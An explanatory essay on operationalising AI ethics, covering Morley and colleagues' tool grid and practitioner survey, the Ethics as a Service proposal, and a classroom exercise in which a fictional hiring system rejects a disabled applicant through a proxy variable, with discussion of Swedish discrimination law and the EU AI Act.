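# Operationalising AI ethics: the studies by Jessica Morley and colleagues and the ACAI 2021 chapter on socio-technical assessment

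## Two works with similar titles and the problem they share

Organisations that build or buy AI systems often commit to ethical principles such as fairness, privacy or transparency. These principles are too general to determine what to build. Operationalising AI ethics means giving people concrete steps to apply to a system and ways to check whether they have taken them.

Two works on the subject have almost the same title and are easily confused. *Operationalising AI ethics: barriers, enablers and next steps* (2021) is a journal article by Jessica Morley, Libby Kinsey, Anat Elhalal, Francesca Garcia, Marta Ziosi and Luciano Floridi, who worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Bologna and Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency. The journal AI & Society published it online on 15 November 2021 and included it in a 2023 issue. *Operationalising AI Ethics: Conducting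 Socio-technical Assessment* is a book chapter by Leila Methnani, Mattias Brännström and Andreas Theodorou of Umeå University in Sweden. It appears on pages 304 to 321 of *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a volume of lecture notes edited by Chetouani, Dignum and colleagues (2023). The bibliographic database dblp dates the chapter to 2021, the year of the course behind it, which makes confusion even more likely.

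That course was the 18th European Advanced Course on AI, or ACAI 2021, which ran in Berlin from 11 to 15 October. It offered 23 tutorials to more than 60 people on site and another 50 online, most of them doctoral students. Methnani and her co-authors taught one of the tutorials, and their chapter is a written version of it in the same order. So the chapter is teaching material, while Morley's article is empirical research based on a survey and interviews with people who make AI systems.

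### The abstraction gap

Both works address the same problem, which Methnani and colleagues call an abstraction gap. Ethics guidelines contain high-level requirements, and people have to apply them in settings that the guidelines do not describe. Morley's group describes the problem in terms of the "what" and the "how" of AI ethics.

Fairness illustrates the gap because people can read it as equal opportunity or as equal outcome. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two towns, and 60 people in one town and 30 in the other meet its standard for a loan. Equal opportunity, on a simple reading, means applying one standard to everybody, so the lender makes 60 loans in the first town and 30 in the second. Equal outcome means making the same number of loans in each town, so the lender has to refuse some people who meet the standard or accept some who do not. Both policies have defenders,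 and both satisfy a guideline that requires only fairness, so somebody has to choose between them before an engineer can build anything. Methnani and colleagues call equal opportunity "equity" and equal outcome "equality", but many other writers reverse these labels.

They answer that progress here does not require a universal morality. An organisation should state openly which interpretation it has adopted, so that others can compare it with the law and social norms.

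The lender's choice also involves much more than its software. Managers set the standard, staff may or may not have the power to overturn a refusal, and applicants learn what to put on the form. A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that shape it and are shaped by it, and Methnani and colleagues hold that AI always belongs to one. The same lending model will lead to different treatment in a bank where a clerk reviews every refusal than in a bank where nobody does, and an auditor who reads only the code will miss the difference.

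The rules in such a system vary in force. A guideline, such as a company's code of conduct, isn't binding, but an organisation can use it to train staff and to show that it took care. A standard is a specification or method that a group of experts has agreed on. Standards are usually voluntary too, but they are much more exact. The WiFi standard, for example, lets devices from different makers work together, and an international standard for personal care robots sets out safety requirements. Methnani and colleagues class guidelines and standards as soft governance, and law, which a state can enforce, as hard governance. When they taught the tutorial, no law dealt specifically with AI, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, was still a proposal. They also distinguish law from ethics. Breaking a law brings legal liability and breaking a social norm brings disapproval, but ethics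 by itself imposes no sanction, and a company can obey the law and still act unethically.

### Agreement on words

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, collected 84 documents that set out principles for ethical AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies and government agencies had each issued a little over a fifth of the documents. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom together, and no African or South American country was represented in its own right.

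The three researchers read the documents for themes and found eleven principles. Transparency came up in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them, but these five each appeared in more than half of a varied set, which looks like the start of a consensus.

Despite this consensus, Jobin and colleagues found that the documents diverged on how to interpret the principles, why they matter, which issues and actors they concern, and how to put them into effect. Some issuers took justice to mean removing bias from data, others a right to appeal against a decision, and others fair access to the benefits of AI. They also disagreed on whether responsibility lies with developers, institutions or the whole industry. Some recommendations conflict. For example, larger and more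 diverse datasets may reduce bias, but using them is hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data.

The researchers reached their count of 68 documents for justice and fairness by grouping terms as different as equality, diversity, accessibility and redress under one heading. Two guidelines can therefore both count towards the agreement without sharing a single recommendation. The figures are good evidence that organisations discuss the same topics, but much weaker evidence that they want the same things.

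### A grid of tools

*From What to How*, by Morley, Floridi, Kinsey and Elhalal, appeared as a preprint in 2019 and as a journal article in 2020. It starts from the agreement on themes, which it calls fragile, and looks for ways to put those themes into practice. As evidence of demand, it cites a survey in which 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources for ethical questions. It also warns of the risks of going without such help, including what Floridi calls ethics shopping, where an organisation picks whichever principles justify what it already does.

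An earlier group of researchers had interviewed developers at five companies and found that they knew ethics might matter, but their employers seemed to give them no tools for it. Morley and colleagues guessed that researchers had developed such tools but companies had not picked them up, so they searched the literature. They ran fifteen search terms, including "privacy", "bias" and "impact assessment", through Google, the academic database Scopus and the preprint server arXiv, and browsed eleven categories of the philosophy index PhilPapers. The first searches, in February 2019, returned more than 1,000 results, and alerts added more until mid-July. They checked whether each result was relevant, whether a developer could act on it, and whether it would work across industries. They reviewed 425 sources in all.

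They sorted what they found into a grid of 35 cells. The rows are five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, which covers both explaining a system and being accountable for it. The columns are seven stages in the life of a machine-learning system, from the business case to monitoring after launch, which they took from the British data protection regulator's auditing framework. Because a principle is too general to match directly with a tool, they first broke each one down into requirements, following the European Commission expert group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The requirements for non-maleficence, for example, include security against attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, and privacy and data protection.

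The cell where non-maleficence meets training and test data shows how a principle can lead to a usable tool. One requirement of non-maleficence is privacy, and one way to respect privacy is to avoid handling data that a program does not need. The tool in the cell, DataMin, is a set of Java files that someone runs where the data originate, before disclosing them. It alters the input so that only the necessary data reach the program. This gives developers something they can install, which the instruction to "avoid harm" does not. But DataMin does not assess the program's purpose, so if the invented lender's scoring rule is unjust, the tool will still supply the data that the rule requires.

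The authors printed the full row for non-maleficence as an illustration:

| Stage | Example of a tool or method |
|---|---|
| Business case | Seven principles of "privacy by design" |
| Design | Step-by-step privacy impact assessment |
| Training and test data | DataMin, which strips out unneeded data |
| Building | Tutorial on making classifiers resist adversarial attacks |
| Testing | Method for verifying that an autonomous agent never deliberately chooses an action it believes unsafe |
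| Deployment | Questions to ask before a public service buys an automated system |
| Monitoring | Privacy audit procedure |

Four of the seven entries concern privacy, although the requirements under the same principle also include effects on people's physical and mental wellbeing. Turning a principle into a tool can narrow its scope, and the parts that remain seem to be those engineers already know how to handle.

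### Where the tools are and where they are missing

Morley and colleagues' reading of the grid supports the same conclusion. The most crowded cell is explicability at the testing stage, and most of its contents are statistical methods for explaining a decision after the system has made it. LIME and SHAP, two well-known examples, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output. Tools for beneficence, by contrast, are concentrated in the early planning stages. Morley and colleagues offer two reasons for the crowding. Explaining an output looks like a problem that mathematics can solve, and explicability seems to serve the other four principles, since people can more easily challenge a system that they can inspect. They accept the second reason only in part, because a list of influential inputs gives a rejected applicant little control over what the lender infers about her and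 does not explain why the lender designed the system that way.

The next pattern they describe is a focus on protecting the individual over the collective. Few tools help a developer assess what a system does to a person, and fewer still deal with its effects on groups or on society. The deployment column, which covers the stage when a system reaches the public, is nearly empty. Their best illustration is counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Suppose a mortgage provider turns a woman down because of her sex. It can truthfully tell her that a much higher income would have got her the loan, without mentioning the actual cause. Each applicant gets an explanation, but none of the explanations reveals the discrimination against women as a group.

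Most of the tools were also hard to use. They came with little guidance on how to apply them, and even where researchers had released code, it was often poorly documented and required a high level of skill. The authors think this problem perpetuates itself. Because hardly anyone has tried the tools in practice, nobody can say what success would look like, and without that, managers have no business case for spending money on better ones.

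The map's reliability depends on the search behind it. "Autonomy" and "beneficence" were categories on PhilPapers but not search terms anywhere else, so a sparse row may partly reflect a limited search. Morley and colleagues set aside tools for single industries, and they acknowledge that they will have missed tools that consultancies keep private. They also left out the large technical literature on defining and measuring fairness, reasoning that a decade of work would not fit in one row of a table. The concentration of tools around explanations is probably real, since none of the search terms named explanations, but the gaps are less certain. The map also dates from 2019, so it is no guide to what a developer could find today.

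### Why the grid is not a checklist

People may be tempted to tick off the table's 35 boxes, which Morley and colleagues say would defeat its purpose. A developer could diligently complete one task per box and still not think about the ethical questions. Members of the same group later criticised the tools themselves in *Ethics as a service* (2021), writing that many diagnose problems without prescribing what to do.

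Morley and colleagues want what Floridi calls pro-ethical design, which leaves people room to reflect and choose. In his example, a speed bump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. A speed camera also discourages speeding, but a driver in an emergency can decide to go fast and pay the fine. The grid is meant to leave developers a similar choice, so it was planned as a searchable database from which they would pick whatever suited their case.

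Morley and colleagues turn to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas for a theory of how such choices could be legitimate. In his discourse ethics, moral norms come from discussion among people who disagree, not from an authority. They give one another reasons, consider the replies, and revise their positions until they reach a decision that everyone involved can accept. Morley and colleagues propose that the tools can take over the role that language plays in this process. A "nutrition label" for a dataset, which lists what the data contain, prompts a team to argue about whether to use them. An audit method lets outsiders question a design and ask for changes.

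The fit with Habermas is imperfect because his approach needs people with opposing views to be present, and a developer alone with a dataset label has nobody to answer. Morley and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that the tools might only help groups who already have the loudest voices to build their own values into systems. They also complain that the tools fail to take the friction out of applied ethics, yet argument among people who disagree is a form of friction, and pro-ethical design depends on making people stop and decide. They partly address these problems by recommending an equal chance for affected people to take part at every stage, tests of the existing tools, and worked examples that follow one principle through a whole project.

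Morley and colleagues had also based the grid on the assumption that everyone who designs or develops AI systems knows about the ethical issues, thinks they are important and is looking for ways to respond. They acknowledged this themselves in the 2021 article, where they used a survey and interviews to try to find out whether it was true.

Methnani, Brännström and Theodorou were not continuing this work, and none of the 59 references in their chapter is to Morley. Their chapter moves from a classroom exercise about a hiring system to RAIN, a framework from Umeå for breaking policies down into requirements. Morley's group started with the individual developer and asked which tools to provide, while the Umeå group started with the whole socio-technical system and asked how the people around it could keep assessing it. Both groups warn that responsible AI must not become a checklist that someone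 completes once and forgets. Because they worked in parallel, their agreement supports this warning more strongly than if one had repeated the other, although they did share some sources. Both cite Jobin's review and draw on the European Commission's guidelines.

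## What AI practitioners told Morley and colleagues

In November 2021, Morley and colleagues published a survey and interviews that tested whether practitioners, meaning anyone who designs, develops or engineers AI systems, want to use a catalogue of ethics tools. The grid was based on the assumption that they do, and it helps only those who do. If practitioners care about ethics but lack the means to act, it makes sense to improve the tools and allow time for using them, although practitioners who don't care won't use the improved tools either.

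By then, most of the same researchers already doubted that tools alone would be enough. They had set out their doubts and a proposal in *Ethics as a service* that June.

### Sharing the work with an outside board

They complained that almost every tool was either too flexible or too strict. A flexible tool lets a company pick whichever reading of fairness suits it, while a strict one applies a single formula everywhere, even though a hospital and a school face different risks and society may not have agreed on an answer for either. The tools were mostly untested, so a company could score its model on a fairness measure without knowing whether using the measure leads to fairer treatment. A team that ran a tool once, as a checklist, could also feel safer than it should.

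The researchers still keep both principles and tools. They compare principles to a constitution, which nobody criticises for failing to regulate medical appliances, because legislators write the detailed rules under it. Medical ethics and research ethics also started from abstract principles, which people in those fields learned to apply through procedures, policies and law. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because courts usually settle what a constitution means. AI principles have no such courts, and much of the proposal is an attempt to find a substitute for them.

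A company that audits itself has a conflict of interest, but outside auditors often arrive after the system is in use, look at only part of it, and can't see data or code that the company treats as secret. *Ethics as a service* therefore proposes splitting the work, as in a cloud computing arrangement where a provider runs the servers and operating systems and customers build their own applications on top.

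An independent, multidisciplinary board would act as the provider. It would negotiate an ethical code with the people affected by the company's products, set a process for applying the code, offer a range of tools shown to work, and regularly audit the company's whole conduct. The company's own practitioners would decide what each principle means for a given product, choose and use the tools, and publish a record of who decided what, when and why. For the hypothetical lender, the board would require the company to define fairness and defend the definition. The lender's team would choose between equal opportunity and equal outcome, and publish its reasons.

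Auditors need that record because they can only examine decisions that were documented, a point *Putting AI ethics to work* draws from the history of financial and environmental checks. The same history shows the value of independence, but the proposal is weaker on this point because the board that writes the code and sets the process would also judge whether they had worked. The researchers list this among their open questions, along with whether to pay board members and who could halt a harmful project. Digital Catapult had begun a partial pilot, but the researchers had no results to report.

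### Fifty-four responses and six interviews

Morley and colleagues used snowball sampling for the survey, posting a link on social media and relevant mailing lists and letting it spread. They received 54 responses. They also interviewed six people working in the UK, whom they chose from start-ups, large technology companies and the public sector. The interviews took place by video and lasted 20 to 60 minutes each. The researchers took notes but did not record them.

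The article lists 15 survey respondents from start-ups, 6 from small and medium-sized companies, 9 from large corporations and 10 from mainly public bodies. These add up to 40 of the 54 respondents, and the article doesn't explain the other 14. It also gives the start-up share as 36%, although 15 out of 54 is 28%.

Because the sample is so small, the main results are easier to judge as numbers of people, worked out here from the percentages:

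| Answer | Share | People, about |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI products ethically is very important | 91% | 49 |
| My company claims to follow privacy and security | 41% | 22 |
| My company claims to follow autonomy and solidarity | 7% | 4 |
| Everyone involved should be responsible for ethical design | 24% | 13 |
| The executive team should be responsible | 13% | 7 |
| I have used ethical design specifications | 13% | 7 |
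| I would find such specifications useful | 28% | 15 |
| I have used an external ethics audit | 6% | 3 |
| I would leave my job over ethical discomfort with a product | 50% | 27 |

The 91% is weaker support for the assumption than it seems, because it doesn't measure how many practitioners in general think ethics is important. People who choose to answer a survey on AI ethics are more likely than their colleagues to care about it. The researchers also suspect that some respondents didn't fully understand the questions and gave the answers they thought were wanted.

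Even among survey respondents, who were probably sympathetic to AI ethics, fewer than two thirds knew whom to approach with a concern, expected to be heard, or had enough time to think through a product's ethics. Respondents said they felt fairly comfortable raising concerns, but the interviewees said the opposite. Several interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who left Google in December 2020. She says the company fired her, which Google disputes. One interviewee wanted to do the right thing, but said "we just don't know what that is or how to do it".

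Some of Morley and colleagues' interpretations go further than the survey questions allow. They take the figures for privacy and autonomy as a sign that practitioners understand ethics narrowly, but the survey asked which principles a respondent's company *claims to abide by*. An engineer can know a great deal about autonomy while working for a firm that never mentions it. The interviews are better evidence, since interviewees repeatedly defined ethical AI as AI that isn't biased. The 13% for executives is also hard to interpret, because respondents who answered "all" may have meant to include them.

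The evidence on tools and costs rests on a few respondents. The number who had design specifications and the number who would find them useful differed by about eight people. For codes of conduct, which 20% had and 24% would find useful, the difference was about two. The researchers describe cost as a major obstacle, yet only 17 respondents named extra cost as a disadvantage of ethical design. Of those 17, 14 (82%) thought that ethical design improves consumer trust and 10 (59%) thought that it improves loyalty.

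A sample like this can show that a problem exists and suggest questions for a larger study, but it can't show how common the problem is or whether start-ups differ from large firms. The researchers say much the same and call their work a pilot.

### What the law leaves open

Morley and colleagues conclude that practitioners act on principles mainly when the law requires them to. Data protection law obliges every company to pay for privacy, so none gains an advantage by skipping it. No comparable law required beneficence or solidarity, so a company that paid for them when its rivals did not would have higher costs.

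The researchers argue that more law would not be a full remedy, because law answers only "could" questions and leaves the "should" questions to ethics. If the lender's model can predict which customers will keep running up late fees, and no law forbids sending them more offers, the lender could send the offers, but its lawyers can't settle whether it should. Laws also take years to write, so practitioners need some other guide in the meantime. When the same grey area keeps causing harm, legislators may eventually step in.

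The two questions overlap more than this suggests. European data protection law requires organisations to process personal data fairly, and nobody can comply without deciding what counts as fair. The survey also creates a problem for the argument, because if firms spend money only when the law compels them, they will neglect the "should" questions however well somebody explains them. The researchers see this and want some way other than law to make ethics enforceable. They and their interviewees suggest unions, whistleblowing policies that outsiders can audit, compulsory insurance against ethical harms, and registration with a professional body, as in medicine. Most of these would need a law to make them binding, with unions the main exception.

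### From a principle to a Python library

Until such changes come, Morley and colleagues want to make existing ethics frameworks more useful, including the Digital Catapult Ethics Framework, which the agency's ethics committee developed for start-ups. As the article declares, they have an interest in this framework because Digital Catapult funded Morley's work on the article, employed three of her co-authors and had Floridi as chair of its ethics advisory board.

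The framework has four levels. For non-maleficence, the top level is the principle itself, explained as privacy, security and caution about what a system can do. The second level restates it as two plainer instructions, to know and manage the risks and to use data responsibly. The third level turns these into questions for a team to discuss, such as whether the training data suit the intended use, and whether the team has examined and documented possible biases and planned how to reduce them. The fourth level links to practical tools, such as Python software libraries that look for bias in data.

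If the lender trained its model on past decisions, the third level would prompt its team to ask who made those decisions and whether they had treated one town more harshly. The team could then use a library from the fourth level to compare refusal rates between the towns. The comparison might show a large difference, but not whether prejudice or income caused it, or what to do about either. For that, the team has to return to the discussion, which the framework models on Habermas's discourse ethics. Members of the ethics committee join the discussion as advisers.

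Companies are meant to use the framework when they ask whether they are building the right system, when they check that they are building it properly, and when they check that it still works as it should in use. One interviewee warned that ethics becomes a burden when it is "something else to do". Morley and colleagues therefore propose making ethics review as routine as code review, in which a second programmer reads a change before it goes into the product. Prompts could appear at set stages in Jira, a program that many software teams use to track tasks, and user researchers could study how a product affects people as well as what they need.

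Programmers already accept interruptions for code review, which makes the comparison with ethics review attractive. But code review works partly because a reviewer can refuse a change and because running the program reveals many faults. An ethics reviewer would often have neither advantage. If a team doesn't know who can act on a concern, someone may just type an answer to a prompt in Jira and close the task.

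Ball and Helliwell (2025), in *The 3D Model of Ethical AI Practice*, respond to the call in *From What to How* with a simpler routine of three stages, each with two questions. In design, a team asks what it is building and whether to build it. In development, it asks how to build the system and why in that way. In deployment, it asks where people can and can't ethically use the system and who will be affected. For the design stage, the team fills in a template on aims, benefits and risks, then completes two sentences beginning "We are building" and "We should/should not".

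Their example is Recall, a Microsoft feature that took a screenshot every few seconds so that users could find earlier work, and at first stored the screenshots in an unencrypted database. A team filling in the template might have written that it should build Recall only with strong security. If the company had then released the feature without encryption, the record would have shown that somebody had foreseen the danger. Ball and Helliwell think the prospect of blame would encourage care, and that a good record could protect staff from becoming scapegoats.

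The most useful part of the model is the question of whether to build, because no fairness library covers it. But the evidence for the model is thin. Ball and Helliwell chose a failure that was already public, and they used the product to infer what Microsoft had overlooked, without access to the company's internal discussions. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the model in practice, that it doesn't translate principles into code, and that it depends on good management and regulation.

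### The same barriers, five years on

Whether any such routine can work depends on conditions inside companies, which researchers understand much better now than they did in 2021. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. The interview studies averaged 27 participants and the surveys 201, so Morley's samples were small even for this field. But recruiting is hard. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveyed AI practitioners about involving outsiders in their work and obtained 130 usable responses and ten interviews.

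Awareness seems to have grown. In studies from before 2023, many developers hadn't considered fairness or explainability relevant to their jobs until a researcher asked, but participants in more recent studies usually had. In 2023, one researcher re-interviewed 26 people first interviewed in 2020, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Practitioners have also started to use fairness toolkits that few knew before 2022. This makes the first part of Morley's assumption safer, at least in the United States and Europe. Only nine of the 161 papers included anybody from Asia, where several studies found that technical staff downplayed the subject.

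The obstacles have changed less. Deng and colleagues count more than 120 papers in which practitioners lacked expertise or training, more than 120 in which companies gave ethics work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 in which the available guidance and tools were too abstract. These counts measure how often researchers hear a complaint rather than how many companies have the problem, but they match the 2021 results closely. Privacy came first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, start-ups had the least capacity for ethics work, and the risk of breaking a law was a powerful argument for funding it.

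Company policy has changed faster. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. The main obstacles to carrying out such policies were knowledge gaps (59%), budget constraints (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, adds that companies have moved responsibility from data teams to dedicated governance staff, whose numbers grew by 17%. Engineers with concerns are now more likely to have someone to raise them with, although that person may not have the power to stop a product.

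Leadership support appears to matter a good deal. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which drew on interviews and a survey of product managers, found that committed leadership was associated with 1.94 to 4.42 times the odds of each responsible practice. The change in likelihood is smaller than the change in odds. If half of managers followed a practice without such support, odds 4.42 times as high would mean that about 82% followed it with support. Having written principles had a similar association, with odds ratios from 1.83 for data privacy to 7.06 for training. This is some evidence that principles are useful, but firms that write them may simply be the ones that already cared.

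*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) challenges Morley's assumption most directly. The researchers sat in on governance and project meetings at a single organisation, talked with developers, and held five longer interviews. They had planned to improve templates, checklists and audits, but found that the more urgent problem was practitioners' disconnection from the whole process and resistance to it. One organisation can't represent an industry, but by attending ordinary meetings, the researchers met people who would probably never have clicked on a survey about ethics, the people Morley's method was most likely to miss.

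People committed to the same cause can still reach opposite conclusions about privacy. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, a field where almost everyone believes in the cause. One had helped to build a support chatbot with no user accounts and a quick-exit button, in case an abuser was watching the screen. Another, who investigated trafficking, held that the right to privacy no longer applies where people are being exploited, and wanted to combine as much data as possible. Both had principles and motivation, so a better tool for translating privacy into design wouldn't have resolved their disagreement. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people's professions and institutions shape which concerns they notice, and that talk of a "gap" between principle and practice obscures this.

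Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, groups the barriers in the literature under four headings: a belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, the division of work among many people, and organisational culture. She lists Ethics as a Service as a promising way forward, but credits it with easing only the division of work. Lack of power to act may be the harder problem. She cites research in which software engineers spotted ethical problems without a checklist, but some kept quiet because they feared for their income or visas. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees, who was building a tool to detect forced labour at sea, wanted to spend time with its intended users, but the fellowship funding the work offered no money, contacts or mandate for this. The developer lost motivation, and the prototype remained unfinished.

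## The classroom case: a hiring system that rejects a qualified applicant

Many respondents to Morley's survey lacked the time to think through a product's ethics. Methnani and colleagues gave the students in their Berlin tutorial that time and other people to argue with. The students played a task force at Protostrategos, a fictional Swedish company whose automated hiring system turns down a well-qualified applicant, and had to decide what the company should do.

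The story comes from Princeton University's *Hiring by Machine* (2018), a case study set in the United States. Methnani and her co-authors moved it to Sweden and added roles, turning it into a "serious game", a game for teaching.

### The task force and its two lists

Army veterans founded Protostrategos as a non-profit that makes software for charities and other non-governmental organisations across the EU. At first it employed only ex-military staff. As business grew, the company dropped that requirement, and its developers built a system called THEMIS to help find new staff. THEMIS passed its internal tests, and the company now hopes to sell it. Because other companies' AI failures have made the news, Protostrategos adds an ethics check and asks a task force to investigate the system and draft a policy for its development and use.

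Each student takes a role on the task force and keeps it throughout. Some roles are inside the company, such as the chief technical officer, who has to fit the technology to the company's goals and may be criminally responsible for what the technology does. Others are outside the company, such as the citizen activist, who doesn't use THEMIS or benefit from it but speaks for underrepresented groups it may affect.

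The students start with the seven requirements in the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. They decide which ones matter for THEMIS, rank them, and explain the ranking, using terms such as "fairness" in a sense they all accept.

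Next they assess THEMIS with one of two lists. The longer is the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), which has over a hundred questions and was revised by the Commission's expert group after a trial with more than 350 participants. Methnani and colleagues describe the assessment as binary. One question is whether the developer has ensured that independent third parties can audit the system (reproduced in Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI*, 2020). Dignum, Nieves and colleagues wrote the shorter list for AI4EU, an EU-funded project, and presented it in *Abbreviated Assessment List to Support the Responsible Development and Use of AI* (2021). It replaces yes-or-no answers with maturity levels, which are graded scores for how well a system meets a requirement.

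Theodorou co-wrote both the shorter list and the chapter. In late 2019, he and other researchers interviewed organisations about the trial version of the longer list, which had 131 questions. Theodorou reports in *Towards AI Governance* that they found it too long and too abstract, and that it mixed questions about a whole company with questions about a single project. They also wanted a way to distinguish maturity levels. A yes-or-no question about bias testing can't distinguish a company that tested once, two years ago, from one that tests every month, but a graded list can. Methnani and colleagues warn that the shorter list may be too short to cover every risk.

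### Helena's rejection

The teachers then reveal that THEMIS has quickly rejected Helena, who had applied for a job that suited her. She asks for feedback, and human resources staff read her application but can't find a reason for the rejection. Helena uses a wheelchair, so the company investigates whether THEMIS discriminated against her. The developers had tried to prevent this by removing all text about disabilities from the system's input. The investigation finds that THEMIS had learned to associate a history of sport with being a good fit for the company, and Helena had expressed no interest in sport.

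This happens whichever list the students chose. Methnani and colleagues wrote the story that way to show that an assessment before launch can't be guaranteed to catch every problem, because a company's own data don't cover everything the system will have to handle outside the company. They want students to conclude that a company also needs ways to deal with incidents after launch.

Because the script fixes the outcome, the exercise illustrates this point but isn't evidence for it. The trial version of the long list asked whether a team had tested its system for specific populations. A team that compared results for wheelchair users could have noticed the gap, but a less careful team could have deleted the word "wheelchair", tested a few applications and ticked yes. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* quotes the expert group's own warning that completing the list isn't evidence of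 legal compliance.

Princeton's version adds another way for testing to fail. Staff came to trust the system because its shortlists matched the ones they would have made themselves, and they gradually stopped checking its work. But a shortlist can look right while leaving out good applicants, and finding them requires someone to read a sample of the rejections.

After the incident, the students discuss whether to withdraw THEMIS, keep it only for internal hires, or sell it to a customer. They consider technical remedies, such as cleaning the data, alongside social and legal ones, and ask what would restore each stakeholder's trust. Finally, they decide whether to change their earlier ranking of the seven requirements or the definitions behind it.

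Some students defended the company's wish to preserve its culture because it had been open about wanting a certain kind of employee. The chapter also suggests that a human recruiter might have rejected Helena too, since people favour applicants who resemble them and nobody can inspect a recruiter's mind. But the staff who read her application thought it should have gone through, which is some evidence against this. Engineers can also rerun THEMIS on the same application with one line changed, which they can't do with a recruiter who remembers the first reading.

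The chapter reports arguments like these but no measurement of what the students learned. It cites an exploratory study of female high school students in Taiwan to support the claim that problem-based learning improves knowledge and motivation, but they are a very different group from doctoral students in Berlin. *CO-BOLD* (Katsarov, Drews and Trittin-Ulbrich, 2023) reports first results from teaching with a comparable game about AI in business.

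### What sport stands for

A proxy variable is a permitted input that carries information about an excluded one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people without a mobility impairment and 20 people with one apply to Protostrategos, and that 70 of the first group and 6 of the second mention sport. If THEMIS passes only applicants who mention sport, it passes 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, even though disability was never an input. Deleting every reference to wheelchairs would not change either figure.

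Methnani and colleagues treat Helena's case as a typical example of this. But many of the company's veterans also use wheelchairs, and they mention sport. THEMIS may therefore have learned to use sport as a sign of military background, which relates to disability differently. Princeton's version supports this reading. In it, the engineers found a strong correlation between sport and military service, and even veterans who no longer played sport usually listed it on their CVs. The rejected applicant had used a wheelchair all her life and had no sporting history.

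The totals of 70 and 6 fit either explanation. The table divides the same invented applicants by military background and shows how many in each group mention sport:

| Applicants | Number | If sport tracks only military background | If sport also tracks disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans without an impairment | 85 | 68 (80%) | 61 (72%) |
| Civilians without an impairment | 15 | 2 (13%) | 9 (60%) |
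| Veterans with an impairment | 5 | 4 (80%) | 4 (80%) |
| Civilians with an impairment | 15 | 2 (13%) | 2 (13%) |

In the third column, an impairment makes no difference to the chance of passing among applicants with the same military background. Applicants with an impairment do worse overall only because fewer of them are veterans. In the last column, civilians without an impairment are more than four times as likely to pass as civilians with one, so the filter particularly disadvantages people like Helena.

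To find out which pattern it has, Protostrategos would need to know four things about each applicant: whether they have a mobility impairment, whether they served in the military, whether they mentioned sport, and whether THEMIS passed them. It would need far more than 15 civilians with an impairment, because one or two people can considerably change the percentage in such a small group. Records of current staff wouldn't be enough, since nearly all current staff are veterans.

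A company that refuses to hold any data on disability can't run this check. European data protection law restricts the use of health data, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amends the AI Act, allows organisations to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data wouldn't be enough, restrict access to the health data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Protostrategos could therefore keep disability out of THEMIS's input and still use it to test the results.

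### The lawyers' defence

The company's lawyers are ready to argue that a lack of interest in sport isn't a protected characteristic under Swedish law. They are right, but this is a defence only against a charge of direct discrimination, which means treating somebody less favourably for a reason associated with a protected characteristic such as disability.

Sweden's *Discrimination Act* also bans indirect discrimination against job applicants. An employer discriminates indirectly by applying a criterion that appears neutral but may put people with a certain disability at a particular disadvantage. The employer has a defence if the criterion has a legitimate purpose and the means are appropriate and necessary to achieve it. EU Directive 2000/78, which obliges member states to ban discrimination at work, contains a very similar test. L&E Global's *Anti-Discrimination Laws in Sweden*, a guide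 by an alliance of employment law firms, lists both direct and indirect discrimination as unlawful.

A preference for sport appears neutral. If real applicants resembled the invented ones, 70% of people without a mobility impairment would pass, compared with 30% of people with one, and Helena wouldn't have to prove that anybody intended this. She also might not have to establish what sport indicates, because the preference can put disabled applicants at a disadvantage even if sport is a sign of military background. A court would have to decide which applicants to compare and whether the gap was large enough.

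The company would then have to justify the criterion. Wanting employees who fit in and stay is probably a legitimate purpose, but a history of playing sport is a poor way to identify them for office jobs in software. Reading the applications properly would serve the purpose better, as the staff showed when they reviewed Helena's. Protostrategos would probably lose on this point.

Methnani and colleagues use the defence to illustrate their distinction between law and ethics, but Helena's case is a weak example because the company may well have broken the law. The chapter doesn't discuss indirect discrimination, which a student playing the company's lawyer would need to know about.

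Helena would still have trouble finding out what had happened. The Act gives a rejected applicant the right to written information about the education, experience and other qualifications of whoever got the interview or the job. That could show her that less qualified people had been chosen, but it wouldn't reveal the preference for sport.

### What the AI Act requires so far

The AI Act aims to make companies look for discrimination in advance, whereas a legal claim usually comes after the harm. The Act sets stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk. These are listed in Annex III and include recruitment and selection, as ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* notes, so a system like THEMIS would be covered. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Employers that use the systems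 will also have duties.

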